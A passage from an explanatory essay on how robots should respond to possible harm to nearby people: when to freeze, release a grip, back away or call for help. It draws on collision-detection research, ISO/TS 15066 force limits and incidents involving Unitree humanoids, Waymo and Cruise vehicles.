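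Other learned falls have similar side effects. The robot in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) protects its head and torso by bracing its arms in a triangle and spreading its legs to lower its body, but the spreading legs could trip someone. *Robot Crash Course* (Strauch, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that limits the impact and lets the user choose the robot's final pose. A designer could perhaps use this method to make a robot land in a compact pose, and combine it with the older work on steering.

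Unlike all these methods, padding works without power. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines soft material with a learned fall that turns the robot so that its padded regions hit the ground first. The learned fall needs motors, but the material would still cushion a robot that collapsed. The stress tests, which included a loss of power in the middle of a dance, measured how well the robot survived. It is a reasonable guess that the padding would also help a person underneath, but the tests didn't measure this.

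### After the fall

A robot that has fallen can still injure people if it keeps moving. Landymore's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* describes footage from China, shared in February 2026, of a Unitree G1 losing its balance in front of a crowd. A man who appeared to be its operator tried to keep it from tipping over. When it hit the ground, it thrashed its limbs in all directions, and one hit him in the face. The video later shows him squatting with a bleeding nose.

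Eren Chen, who shared the footage and claims to work for the rival company Booster Robotics, said Unitree's software had learned in training to do whatever it takes to stand up after a fall, and that the kick was part of that attempt. Chen may have had a commercial motive, and Landymore includes no explanation from Unitree. But in other videos G1s often thrash after they fall, which fits Chen's explanation.

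If Chen is right, the robot did what its training rewarded, and the mistake was to start getting up with a man within reach. Getting up quickly is a common goal in this field. For example, Xu, Li and colleagues trained a single network to avoid falls, soften them and bring a G1 back to its feet (*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, 2025). That is useful in an empty warehouse, but near people a fallen robot should freeze and get up only after checking that nobody is close, because people tend to approach a fallen robot to help it, as this man did.

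Freezing is also easier once a robot is lying on the floor. The main objection to cutting a robot's power is that it might fall, and this one can barely fall any further. If it has landed on someone, though, it may have to move before they can get out.

### Harm from a motionless robot

A robot that stands still can frighten someone, block their way or leave them exposed to an attacker. In March 2026, news outlets reported that a 70-year-old woman in Macau had stopped on the pavement to use her phone and then realised that a G1 humanoid robot was standing directly behind her. IBTimes UK's *Macau Police Detain Humanoid Robot After 'Harassing' 70-Year-Old Woman* reports that the robot could not get round her and had waited with its lights on. She shouted that it was making her heart race, and it raised both arms. The police confirmed that it never touched her. She went to hospital, where staff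 examined and discharged her, and she made no complaint.

A man in his fifties told the police that he had been testing the robot for use at promotional events. IBTimes UK does not report whether he was steering it by remote control, so the incident may reflect his judgment more than the robot's software. Either way, waiting was the right choice by the standards of physical safety, since a stationary robot satisfies the separation formula at any distance. The robot frightened her because it waited close behind her, where she couldn't see it. A robot that has to wait for someone should stop further back and preferably in view. Raising its arms was a sudden movement by a machine that had just scared her, though the gesture may have looked harmless to whoever designed or commanded it.

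In the second case, in Pittsburgh in October 2019, a doctoral student who uses a powered wheelchair, Emily Ackerman, reported that a Starship delivery robot had stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to finish crossing a road. She said the traffic lights changed while she was still in the road, and she had to force her chair up over the kerb beside the ramp. The University of Pittsburgh paused the trial of the robots. Someone walking could have stepped round the robot, so a designer who tested it only with people on foot might never have discovered the problem.

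When many robots stop at once, they can block a whole district. In a letter quoted in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026), San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote that driverless taxis "became immobilized in travel lanes, blocking key streets" after the city's fireworks. Waymo, which runs the taxis, responded by listing other large events that its cars had served successfully. Stopping may be sensible for one confused car on a quiet street, but cars with the same software are likely to become confused in the same conditions.

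Stopping can also harm the people a robot is carrying. Driverless taxis stop for anyone in front of them, and harassers have learned to use this. KQED reported that two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car could not move forward without hitting them, so she had to sit there while they gestured at her.

A worse attack followed on 9 May 2026. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* summarises a report that one of two men grabbed a Waymo's bumper at a San Francisco junction and the car stayed where it was. The men smashed its windows and climbed on it. The passenger asked remote support to move the car, but remote support declined. He later reported a possible cut from the glass and said he had feared the men would kill him. Barmann writes that the passenger spent about ten minutes inside and had no way to sound the horn.

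Waymo later refused to give the passenger the car's video of the attack, according to Barmann, and the San Francisco police couldn't seek a warrant for it unless the company wanted to press charges. Barmann also writes that Waymo has done little to address the danger to passengers. The previous summer, the authorities charged a man with felony vandalism over four attacks on the company's cars. Prosecution may deter some attackers, but it can't help a passenger during those ten minutes.

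Trapping a self-driving car takes no special skill. In November 2026, Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* relayed reports of a man who stopped in front of Waymo vehicles, surrounded them with traffic cones and threw eggs. Waymo counted at least 30 egg attacks. The reports mention no passengers, and the vehicles suffered no lasting damage. Denver prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges but kept looking for legal ways to stop him.

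The cars should stay still when someone blocks them, even if that person seems hostile, because this protects whoever is in front. A man with his hands on the bumper may be an attacker, or he may have stumbled, or he may be trying to warn the passenger about something under the car. Software that drove at people whenever it judged them hostile would sooner or later drive at someone harmless and could kill them. The failure on 9 May was that nothing else happened for ten minutes, although sounding the horn, reversing cautiously if the road behind was clear, or calling the police would not have endangered anyone in front.

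These cases involve cars and passengers, so they apply only partly to other robots. The closest parallel is probably a care robot carrying its owner in its arms or on its seat. If someone else blocks the robot's way and it freezes, the owner has to stay there too.

### Conditions for freezing

Freezing makes most sense when the robot's own movement is the most likely source of danger. If someone screams as a robot rolls towards them, stopping removes one possible cause at once. If they were screaming at a spider, the pause barely inconveniences them. Freezing is a poor choice when the harm will continue while the robot stands there, as with a fire, an attacker or a grip that is too tight. A robot that is pinning someone would keep hurting them if it froze, so it needs to release them.

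The robot must also be able to hold the position it stops in. A wheeled base on level ground can do so without power. A humanoid needs a balanced stance, working motors and enough free space to fall without hitting anyone. If it lacks these, it should slow down and get into a stable stance before stopping. A robot that stops on a ramp, in a doorway or on a railway crossing should move to the nearest clear spot, unless that would take it towards the person it stopped for. It therefore needs to know in advance which places people need kept clear.

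How long a robot freezes may matter more than whether it freezes at all. If each freeze lasted five seconds, the robot described earlier, which raised about two false alarms a day, would lose about ten seconds a day. Five seconds is long enough for a vision-language model to give an answer, or for a person to say what is wrong. If every freeze lasted until an operator arrived to reset the robot, two false alarms could stop it for most of a morning and leave it in somebody's way the whole time. A short freeze followed by a second check is therefore a reasonable first response for most robots that aren't touching anyone.

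If an older person cries out while a robot is holding their forearm, the robot can stop its base and briefly hold its arm steady while it senses whether their weight is dropping, because a steady arm may keep them upright. If their weight is not dropping and they are pulling their arm away, staying still any longer may prolong the pain.

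## When a robot should let go

A robot can end contact by letting its arm yield, so that a person can push it aside, or by opening its gripper. If it is carrying an object or a person, it can set them down or hand them over, and let go once something else bears the weight. A robot may need to combine these, because its gripper can still be closed around someone's wrist when the arm yields, and opening the gripper can leave the arm resting on their chest.

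### Sensing a push without touch sensors

Many robot arms have no touch-sensitive skin, so they detect outside forces by comparing their actual motion with their expected motion. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) compares several ways to do this and favours one called the momentum observer.

A robot knows how much torque (turning force) its motors are applying, and it can calculate the effects of gravity and of its own motion. From these it works out how much momentum each joint should have gained, then subtracts that from the momentum the joint actually has. The difference, multiplied by a gain K, is the residual r:

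r(t) = K × [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫ (τ − β + r) ds ], with the integral running from 0 to t

Here p is the momentum, which the robot gets from its joint speeds and a model of how its mass is distributed. The motor torque is τ, and β is the model's estimate of the torque that gravity and the arm's own motion account for. If the model is accurate, the equation reduces to:

dr/dt = K × (τ_ext − r)

where τ_ext is the torque from outside, such as a person's push. The residual therefore follows the push with a lag of about 1/K seconds.

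Suppose K is 100 per second and the robot reacts when a residual passes 5 newton-metres. A sudden, steady push of 10 newton-metres crosses that threshold in about 7 milliseconds, and a push of 6 newton-metres crosses it in about 18 milliseconds. A push of 4 newton-metres never crosses it, however long it lasts. To set the threshold, Haddadin and colleagues run the robot without touching it, take the largest residual and add a margin. This keeps false alarms rare, but the robot may miss light contacts.

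The residuals also show roughly where the contact is. A push on one segment of an arm creates torque only in the joints between that segment and the base, so the last joint with a residual marks the segment being touched. The method also works on a stationary arm, so a robot that has frozen can still detect someone pushing against it. A similar method based on energy can miss a blow to an arm at rest.

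A robot can't detect how hard it is gripping someone from the torques at its arm joints. When two fingers squeeze a wrist from opposite sides, their forces cancel out before they reach those joints, so the difference between measured and expected torque stays near zero however hard the fingers press. A robot that holds people needs a separate force sensor in its hand.

### Stopping, yielding and pulling back

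In *Collision Detection and Reaction* (2008), Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) compared how a robot arm can respond after detecting a collision. Their 14-kilogram arm could carry on, stop, go compliant or pull back from the force. A compliant arm's motors support only its own weight, so a person can move it easily. The group also tried making the arm feel lighter than it was, but this worked much like ordinary compliance.

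Researchers drove a robot arm at 0.4 metres per second into a sprung sled that imitated a human arm. The force peaked within 25 milliseconds, and none of the robot's reactions reduced that peak. After the peak, stopping and pulling back broke contact fastest, but the sled sprang back and hit the robot again. When the robot went compliant instead, the force faded to zero in under 400 milliseconds. The researchers recommended pulling back first and then going compliant.

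The robot arm then hit people who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. In chest impacts at 0.7 metres per second, it detected the collision within about 14 milliseconds. Whether it then stopped or yielded when pushed, the force stayed below about 75 newtons and fell to zero within 100 milliseconds. When it kept moving, the force passed 150 newtons, the limit proposed in the industrial robot standard of the time. In impacts on an outstretched arm at 1.5 metres per second, neither reaction reduced the force of the initial impact, but both ended the contact soon afterwards.

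Stopping may work about as well as yielding when the person is free to move away. A hard blow to the head lasts only 4 to 10 milliseconds, so no reaction helps much, and the robot has to be moving slowly enough beforehand.

Later experiments show the value of pulling back, but also its risks. In *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023), pulling back kept contact forces to 70 newtons at speeds of up to 0.4 metres per second on a parallel robot, in which several linked arms move a single platform. In *Safe Robot Reflexes*, Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues tested ten reactions on a Franka arm. To test what happens when there is something behind the robot, they put an obstacle above the arm and a device imitating a human hand below it, so that an arm recoiling from the obstacle would move towards the hand.

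Some of the reactions made the arm retreat faster the harder the contact pushed it, and it moved so fast that it exceeded its own limits and shut down with an error. A variant meant to halt after 2 centimetres hit the hand and kept pressing on it. When the arm retracted a fixed 9 centimetres, it also hit the hand, though the forces stayed within limits. A robot that jerks away from an adult could likewise hit a child standing behind the robot, so it should pull back only into space known to be clear.

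Vorndamme and colleagues judged stopping and plain compliance to be the most effective reactions for their task. They advise stopping when the person can move freely, because the robot can then easily resume its work, and switching to compliance when the person is trapped.

### Blows and squeezes

The specification ISO/TS 15066 sets separate force limits for brief and sustained contact. Someone who can recoil moves with a blow, which shortens the contact and limits how far the blow compresses the body. A hand caught between a robot and a table can't recoil, and the force lasts as long as the robot keeps pressing.

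The table gives three of the limits for sustained contact, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023). According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), the limits for brief contact are twice as high, except for the face, skull and forehead, where the specification allows no increase. The last column is calculated from the specification's model of the body, which treats each region as a spring of known stiffness.

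| Body region | Sustained limit | Brief limit | Compression that reaches the sustained limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 5.6 mm |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N | 11 mm |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 1.9 mm |

The forces of 70 to 75 newtons in the DLR and parallel-robot experiments are below all of these limits. However, the specification covers workplaces, so its limits are a poor guide to what a child or a frail older person can tolerate. The specification also limits pressure because the same force does more damage through a narrow edge than through a broad pad.

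It isn't always clear which force limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper that shares its name with the specification, notes that the document defines sustained contact in two ways. One definition requires only that the body part can't move freely, while the other also requires the force to last for an extended time. A hand that a robot pins for a tenth of a second fits the first definition but arguably not the second, so its limit could be 140 or 280 newtons. Designers who can't tell whether people will be able to pull away should use the lower figure.

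### Freeing someone who is trapped

The same model of the body shows why stopping is not enough when a robot is pinning someone. Suppose an arm has pressed 2 millimetres into a hand lying on a table. At the specification's stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the force is 150 newtons, above the sustained limit. If the arm freezes there, the force stays at 150 newtons until somebody intervenes, whereas backing off by one millimetre would halve it.

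The robot has very little time to stop before it presses too hard on a trapped hand. At 0.25 metres per second, it travels 2.5 millimetres in a hundredth of a second, enough to raise the force on the hand from zero to nearly 190 newtons. Real arms flex, so the force would build up more slowly, but it could still exceed the limit before the arm stopped.

According to Vorndamme and colleagues, most real injuries from robot collisions, and especially deaths, result from the force that continues after the first impact. This is why rapid stops became the standard reaction. Stopping keeps that force from increasing but doesn't necessarily relieve it.

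How a robot stops also affects how easily a trapped person can be freed. In one set of tests, the stopping arm took the position where it had detected the contact as its new target, so if it overshot, its motors would move it back there and relieve some of the squeeze. An arm that locks its brakes stays where it came to rest, and the trapped person can't push it away. If the stop also cuts the power, as in stop categories 0 and 1, the arm can't back off by itself. Someone has to restore the power or release the brakes by hand, while supporting the arm so it doesn't drop onto the person.

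If the power is still on, the robot can make its joints compliant so that the person can push it away. This works only if the person is conscious, is strong enough and has a free limb. The software must also account for the weight of anything the robot is carrying. If the gripper is holding a 2-kilogram pan but the software is set for an empty gripper, the arm will sink with a force of about 20 newtons, possibly onto the hand it is meant to free.

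Pulling back is better for someone who has fainted, because it doesn't require the person to do anything. The robot should move straight off the body part, because sliding sideways while still pressing can tear skin. Retracing the last few centimetres of its path is usually sensible, since that space was clear a moment earlier. Retracing won't always work if the robot has caught someone between two of its own segments, in which case it has to open the joint trapping them.

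All of this depends on the robot detecting that it has trapped someone, and the classifiers for this still make mistakes. The duration of the contact is a simpler clue. In the DLR chest impacts, people who were free to move lost contact with the arm within 100 milliseconds. If a robot has stopped and still measures a steady force after that time, the person may be unable to move away. The robot could then yield well before the half-second mark at which Vorndamme and colleagues count a contact as clamping. This rule is extrapolated from collisions with a few healthy adults.

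A rule that treats steady force as a sign that someone is trapped would misfire when a person leans on the robot, because leaning also produces a steady force. The direction of the force could help to separate the two cases. A leaning person mostly pushes down, while a trapped person pushes back towards where the robot came from. If the robot was moving upwards when it made contact, both would push down, and the robot would need a camera or an answer from the person to tell the cases apart.

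### Deciding that a pull means "let go"

When one person hands another a mug, the giver relaxes their grip as the other takes the weight. A robot can follow the same rule by measuring the load on its gripper and adjusting its grip to match. The minimum grip depends on friction:

F = W / 2μ

F is the force each of the two fingers must apply, W is the load the gripper still carries, and μ is the coefficient of friction between the fingers and the mug.

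A full mug might weigh 0.6 kilograms, so the load is 5.9 newtons. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 5.9 newtons, plus a margin. Once the receiver has taken half the weight, the fingers can press half as hard. If the receiver loses hold of the mug, the load rises again and the robot tightens its grip. The robot should open its fingers fully only after the load has fallen almost to zero and stayed there.

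The collision sensing described earlier may be too coarse to tell a robot when to let go. Vorndamme and colleagues set their arm to react to outside forces above 10 newtons, so that it never raised a false alarm. A person could take the full weight of the mug without reaching that threshold. A robot that hands things over therefore needs a more sensitive force sensor in its wrist or fingers.

The robot must also distinguish a pull from a bump. The force in the DLR sled test peaked within 25 milliseconds, so a robot that waits 250 milliseconds before opening its hand would ignore the first jolt of a similar knock. The delay would inconvenience the receiver very little. But Vorndamme and colleagues warn that task forces are hard to distinguish from collision forces using only a robot's internal sensors. A camera that shows whether the receiver's fingers are round the mug would be a useful second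 check.

The same rule can be dangerous if the robot is holding a person. When someone stumbles, they put more weight on the gripper and it tightens, which may save them from a fall. But someone trying to wrench their wrist free also increases the load, so the robot would grip harder the more they struggled. A robot that holds people has to consider the direction of the force as well as its size, which the contact classifier built by Lippi and colleagues did not do. A steadily growing downward force suggests that the person needs support, while sharp tugs towards their own body suggest that they want to get away.

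Grip force should also have an upper limit, whatever the load. A robot that can keep someone upright only by crushing their wrist should support them somewhere else, such as under the forearm or round the back.

### When the hand should stay closed

Opening the hand is hard to undo. A mug dropped from 1 metre reaches the floor in about 0.45 seconds, so a robot that realises its mistake has little chance of catching it. If a robot is holding a hot drink over someone's lap and they scream, it should generally keep its fingers closed and hold the mug level while it finds out why. If the mug is burning them, moving it away will help more than dropping it.

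An arm can yield without tipping what it holds. One of the reactions that Vorndamme and colleagues tested lets a person push the arm in any direction while the motors keep the gripper at a constant angle. When the arm carried a container of screws that had to stay upright, this reaction kept the tilt within their limit of 10 degrees, but one of the most compliant reactions did not. They set no limit on acceleration because the container held no liquid that could spill. A robot carrying coffee would need such a limit, and would have to resist a hard shove more than an empty-handed robot would.

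A robot holding a heavy load should lower it until a table or the floor takes the weight, and let go only when the gripper's sensor shows that this has happened. It also has to check that nobody's foot or hand is underneath. If it can't see the surface, holding the load still and calling for help is probably safer than lowering it.

This matters most when a robot is holding a person. Suppose it has lifted someone weighing 70 kilograms half a metre above a bed when they cry out. If the robot opened its arms, the person would land in about a third of a second with some 340 joules of energy. Lowering them at a tenth of a metre per second would take five seconds. If the robot's arm is digging into their ribs, the slow descent will hurt, but it is much less likely to cause a serious injury than the fall. The robot could also shift some of the weight to its other arm on the way down.

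A person whose feet are on the floor may still not be ready to stand. If the robot is carrying 30% of a 60-kilogram person's weight, letting go would suddenly put about 180 more newtons on their legs. The robot should reduce its support gradually, and stop reducing it if the person begins to sink.

Designers also have to decide what the hand does when it loses power. A spring or a self-locking screw can keep it closed, which suits a robot that carries hot pans or lifts people. A hand that guides people by the wrist should let them pull free. A robot that does both could have a hand that stays closed without power but has a mechanical release that the person, or someone nearby, can operate without tools.

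### The hug in Xi'an

In April 2026, a humanoid robot seized a student during a dance performance at a sports event at Xi'an Eurasia University in China. Asia Business Daily's *Robocop T800 Patrols Chinese Streets* gives the date as the 23rd. *Humanoid Robot Grabs Student in China, Fueling Public Demo Safety Concerns* (Ticong, 2026) describes a video in which the robot turned towards the student, moved closer and pulled her into an embrace before staff separated them. She was not injured and later declined to give interviews.

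A university staff member denied that the hug was part of the routine and blamed a malfunction in the robot's AI program. Rediff's *Robot's Unexpected Hug Sparks AI Safety Debate In China* (2026) reports that the robot's supplier blamed interference from several drones flying at the venue. The OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents interference as the established cause. The only support for this in the news reports is the claim of the supplier, which had an interest in blaming something other than its robot.

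Gao Huan, a robotics and AI specialist at Chongqing Normal University, thought the most likely causes of the robot's abnormal behavior were a fault in motion control, a deviation from the planned movement or inadequate safety backups. Gao thought it was more important to ask why the robot could still reach a person after the abnormal behavior began. Gao's recommendations include rehearsals, safety distances, emergency stops and human supervision.

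An emergency stop would have helped if someone had pressed it while the robot was still approaching. Once its arms were round her, freezing the robot could have trapped her in them. The staff freed her by pulling the robot away, though it's unclear from the reports whether its arms were still closed when they did. Dragging a humanoid away while its arms are closed round someone may pull the person along, and both could fall if the robot loses its balance.

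A better default action for a robot in this position would be to open its arms along the same path they closed, while its legs keep it balanced. It could do this when the person inside pushes, or when it detects any contact with both arms that was not part of the routine. The robot can calculate its residuals on board, so the release would still work if drones were jamming its radio link. This would need more development than on a fixed arm, because the momentum calculation has to account for the movement of the humanoid's whole body. A false alarm would only cut short a hug that the dancer was expecting.

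## When a robot should move away

A robot that has let go of someone may still be standing over them or blocking the door. Retreating gives the person room, but it also adds movement to a situation the robot may have misread. A wheeled robot on level ground usually wastes a few seconds if it stops by mistake, but it may run into someone it hadn't detected if it reverses by mistake.

### What a robot must know before it moves

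A robot can brake without knowing anything about the space around it. To retreat, it needs a path that will stay clear while it moves. It also needs good evidence that nobody is underneath it, caught on it or holding on to it.

Many robots sense less behind them than in front. *Autonomy, Social Agency, and the Integration of Human and Robot Environments* (Thomas, 2019) describes doorway experiments with a wheeled robot that detected people with a forward-facing laser scanner. It relied on rear sonar to avoid collisions when reversing. Sonar can detect an obstacle but can't distinguish a chair from a toddler.

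A robot needs a lot of clear floor behind it to back away safely, even over a short distance. If the care robot from the separation example backs away at 0.2 metres per second, it takes half a second to stop, and an adult approaching from behind would walk 0.8 metres in that time. The robot's own travel adds 8 centimetres, and the allowance for reach and measurement error adds 20 centimetres. The robot therefore has to begin stopping when the adult is about 1.1 metres behind it, or 1.8 metres for a child running at 3 metres per second. These distances apply even if the robot is backing up only 20 centimetres.

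If the robot is holding someone, it has to release them before it moves, or it will pull them along. If someone is leaning on it, moving away would remove their support as suddenly as letting go of them would. The robot should stop at once if a force builds up as it starts to move, because this is a sign that something is attached.

### From withdrawing an arm to leaving the room

The smallest retreat is to withdraw an arm while the base stays still. This poses no new risk to anyone near the wheels or feet, but the arm still needs clear space to move into, as tests by Vorndamme and colleagues showed.

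A robot can also back off a short way to let someone pass, or retrace the last part of its path, but that path doesn't stay clear for long. An adult can reach a spot 2 metres away in little more than a second. If a care robot is leading an older person to the bathroom, that person is walking in the space the robot has just left.

Leaving the area makes most sense when the robot itself is upsetting someone and another person can look after them. Researchers have tried this with robots that flee from children, and some remote operators can order a vehicle to a safe position. But a robot that leaves the room after someone falls can no longer see whether the person is moving, and it may have to cross a lot of floor it hasn't checked.

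### Backing off in corridors and doorways

People can't easily tell whether a robot standing still in a narrow corridor is waiting for them to pass or about to set off. A small movement backwards should make the robot's intention clearer. Engineers modelled this gesture on human hesitation and first used it in industrial robot arms.

In *Back-off* (2021), researchers at the Technical University of Munich interviewed 167 people about videos of a robot using four movement strategies. Backing off was the easiest to understand. They then had 78 people meet a real robot at a bottleneck, where it either stopped and waited or backed off by a short or a long distance. According to *Design of a hesitant movement gesture for mobile robots* (Reinhardt and Bengler, 2021), the robot reversed 19 centimetres in 1 second or 54 centimetres in 3 seconds, at no more than 0.2 metres per second.

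People got past the robot more efficiently when it backed off briefly than when it stopped, but this improvement didn't appear until their second encounter. By the third, they lost little time whichever strategy the robot used. This timing limits how useful backing off would be in an alarming situation, since a person startled by an unfamiliar robot is often meeting it for the first time.

How far a robot should move away also depends on its size. Reinhardt and Bengler gave 50 people virtual-reality headsets and asked them to set how far a robot should reverse to show that it was giving way. The robots were scaled versions of Starship's delivery robot, from 17.5 centimetres to 1.2 metres long. People wanted larger robots to reverse further, and it made little difference whether they watched from the front or the side. People often underestimate distances in virtual reality, so the exact distances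 may not carry over to real corridors. Still, a large care robot in a small bathroom might not have room to reverse far enough for people to see that it is giving way.

Thomas, working with Richard Vaughan at Simon Fraser University, tested a robot that negotiates for a doorway. When it found a person in its way, it backed up 15 centimetres and waited. If the person came forward, it reversed further and turned aside. Otherwise it drove through after 2 seconds if it was supposed to have right of way, or after 8 seconds if it wasn't. Twenty people, mostly students, each met the robot ten times at a door 97 centimetres wide.

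When the person was closer to the door, they went through first in almost every encounter. Ratings were mostly favourable, though people found the robot's intentions relatively unclear in the first trial, before anyone had told them what the experiment was about. One participant said the robot "dodged me on the narrow path, like a human being". Others found it slow, or pointed out that a person would have known which way to step to clear the door faster. In a later version, the robot decided early who should go first and acted on it, which sharply divided the participants.

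Both sets of experiments suggest that people can understand a robot that backs off, especially once they have seen it do so. Neither shows that backing off feels safer than stopping. The Munich group reported how readable the movement was and how efficiently people walked. Thomas asked about clarity and satisfaction, and did not include a robot that only stopped. In Akalin and colleagues' quiz-game experiment, people who felt more in control also felt safer, so a robot that visibly gives way may well be reassuring. But the people in the doorway experiments were calm and wanted to get through. Someone in pain might not notice a 19-centimetre movement, or might be frightened by it.

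The gesture offers almost no physical protection, either. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 19 centimetres in about 0.06 seconds.

A robot that always gives way also encourages people to take advantage of it. Five of Thomas's 20 participants consistently ignored the robot's right of way, and some participants said they advanced on it out of curiosity. When the robot was supposed to go first, trials took 19.6 seconds on average if the person pushed ahead and 14.3 seconds if they let it through. A delay of a few seconds hardly matters, but a group of curious children could drive such a robot into a corner, where it could no longer retreat.

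### Retreating from a battery

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a more direct comparison between moving away and staying still, using a simulated robot arm that carried objects past a charged battery. A metal object too close to both terminals at once could short-circuit the battery. The arm ran on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements).

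The group added a safety filter, software that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces those it classifies as unsafe. They compared four replacements: holding the arm still, retreating in the direction that most increased its clearance, making roughly the smallest correction the filter would accept, and taking the first acceptable action from a list that began with those closest to the original command.

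The table shows results for a filter that rejected movements that would bring the object too close to both terminals. Each row covers 192 runs, and a run counts as hazardous if the object ever came within 20 millimetres of both terminals.

| Replacement action | Runs that completed the task | Hazardous runs | Share of movements rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
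| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable action | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Across three versions of the filter, holding still lowered the success rate by 28.1 to 30.2 percentage points compared with retreating, without making the runs safer. Judging by the share of rejected movements, this is probably because an arm that holds still stays beside the hazard, where its controller keeps proposing much the same unsafe movement. Retreating takes the arm to a place where it can continue. The two gentler corrections kept the arm moving but left it close to the limit, so it ended up in danger more often.

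The disadvantage of holding still was much smaller in a second test, which used a different version of the model and a bowl-carrying task. With one version of the filter, the robot completed 56.2% of runs whether it held still or retreated. Retreating was still somewhat safer, with 6.2% of runs hazardous compared with 9.4% for holding still, but the difference was only six runs.

Retreat also depended on the filter having an accurate size for the object the arm was carrying. When Cao and colleagues added errors to that size with a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the hazard rate for one filter rose from 1.6% to 12.0%. Errors twice as large in the positions of the terminals raised it only to 9.4%. If the filter underestimates the object's size, it overestimates every clearance, whereas errors in the two terminal positions are independent and can partly offset each other.

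The comparison is weak evidence about robots near people, because the simulation had no people in it. The terminals never moved, the filter normally received their exact positions, and moving away from them was the right response. A frightened child, however, may run behind the robot. The simulated arm also had nobody to ask, while a robot that freezes in someone's home may be told within seconds that everything is fine. The results therefore support retreating from a known, fixed hazard, such as a hot stove, more than they support retreating from a person whose cry the robot can't interpret.

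### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath it. The taxi's owner, Cruise, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the cause. Cruise (2024) released Exponent's analysis together with a law firm's investigation.

The woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal and had paused in the lane next to the taxi's. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at 35 kilometres per hour and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi started braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 30 kilometres per hour. Its front left wheel ran over her, and the taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact.

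It stayed still for about a twentieth of a second, then drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 12 kilometres per hour. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after first hitting her.

Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision based on what the car had hit, where and how severely. It could make an emergency stop or pull over into the outermost lane to get out of traffic. It inferred the point of impact from where it had tracked the object just before the collision. The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision. It treated that as less severe, so it pulled over.

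The car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software rejected the spot. According to the law firm's investigation, Cruise's cars would travel up to 100 feet (30 metres) or a full block looking for a place to pull over.

The software's critical error was about where the woman was. It had lost track of her as a pedestrian, but after a collision it treated anything that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person, so recognising her as one would not by itself have prevented the pullover. Misjudging where someone is differs from misjudging what they feel, but either error can lead a robot to move when it should stay where it is.

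One of the car's cameras showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not identify them. At 3.8 seconds, the resistance of her body made a wheel spin. Two seconds later, a mismatch between the wheels' rotations led the software to register a fault in the car. The car began to stop because of this apparent fault, and the software still had not identified a person.

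Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) assuming that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company commissioned them. Exponent's conclusion is more credible because it counts against Cruise.

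Koopman argues that the car should have waited for its remote operators, who connected within five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already pulling over. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to move so quickly because people had criticised earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, trying to reduce the harm from unnecessary stops made the cars more likely to move when they should have waited.

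Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed how it detects and responds to collisions. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the car would have remained stationary with the update. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven just over 5 million miles when the crash happened. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between about 5% and 39%, so either Cruise was unlucky or it underestimated the risk. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) cites the recall and the end of Cruise's operations.

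If the taxi had stayed still, the woman would have remained trapped but would not have been dragged. When the emergency services arrived, they asked the remote operators to keep the car still until they could get her out. Reversing after the first stop could have been just as dangerous, because the car had just driven over her. A robot arm can back away from a trapped hand because it can sense where the contact is, but the taxi's software had wrongly located the woman beside the car when she was under it.

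Koopman recommends that, after a collision, a vehicle locate every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it, before it moves. The same rule would suit a care robot. Someone who was within arm's reach a second ago but is now out of the camera's view is more likely to be on the floor beside the robot than outside the room. The robot should keep its base still until it learns the person's location from another camera, a bystander or the person themselves. Meanwhile, it can lift its empty arm out of the way through space it can see.

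## When a robot should call for help

A care robot that has lost sight of the person beside it can ask a bystander where that person is, or contact a remote operator, who sees the robot's camera feed from another building. If someone may be badly hurt, it can also contact emergency services.

A call for help doesn't make anyone safer until someone answers it and acts. The robot may be holding a person or blocking their way, so it needs a default physical action to carry out while it waits.

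### How long a robot can wait for an answer

The longest a robot can safely wait, W, is the time left before someone comes to harm, H, minus the time its own action would take, A:

W = H − A

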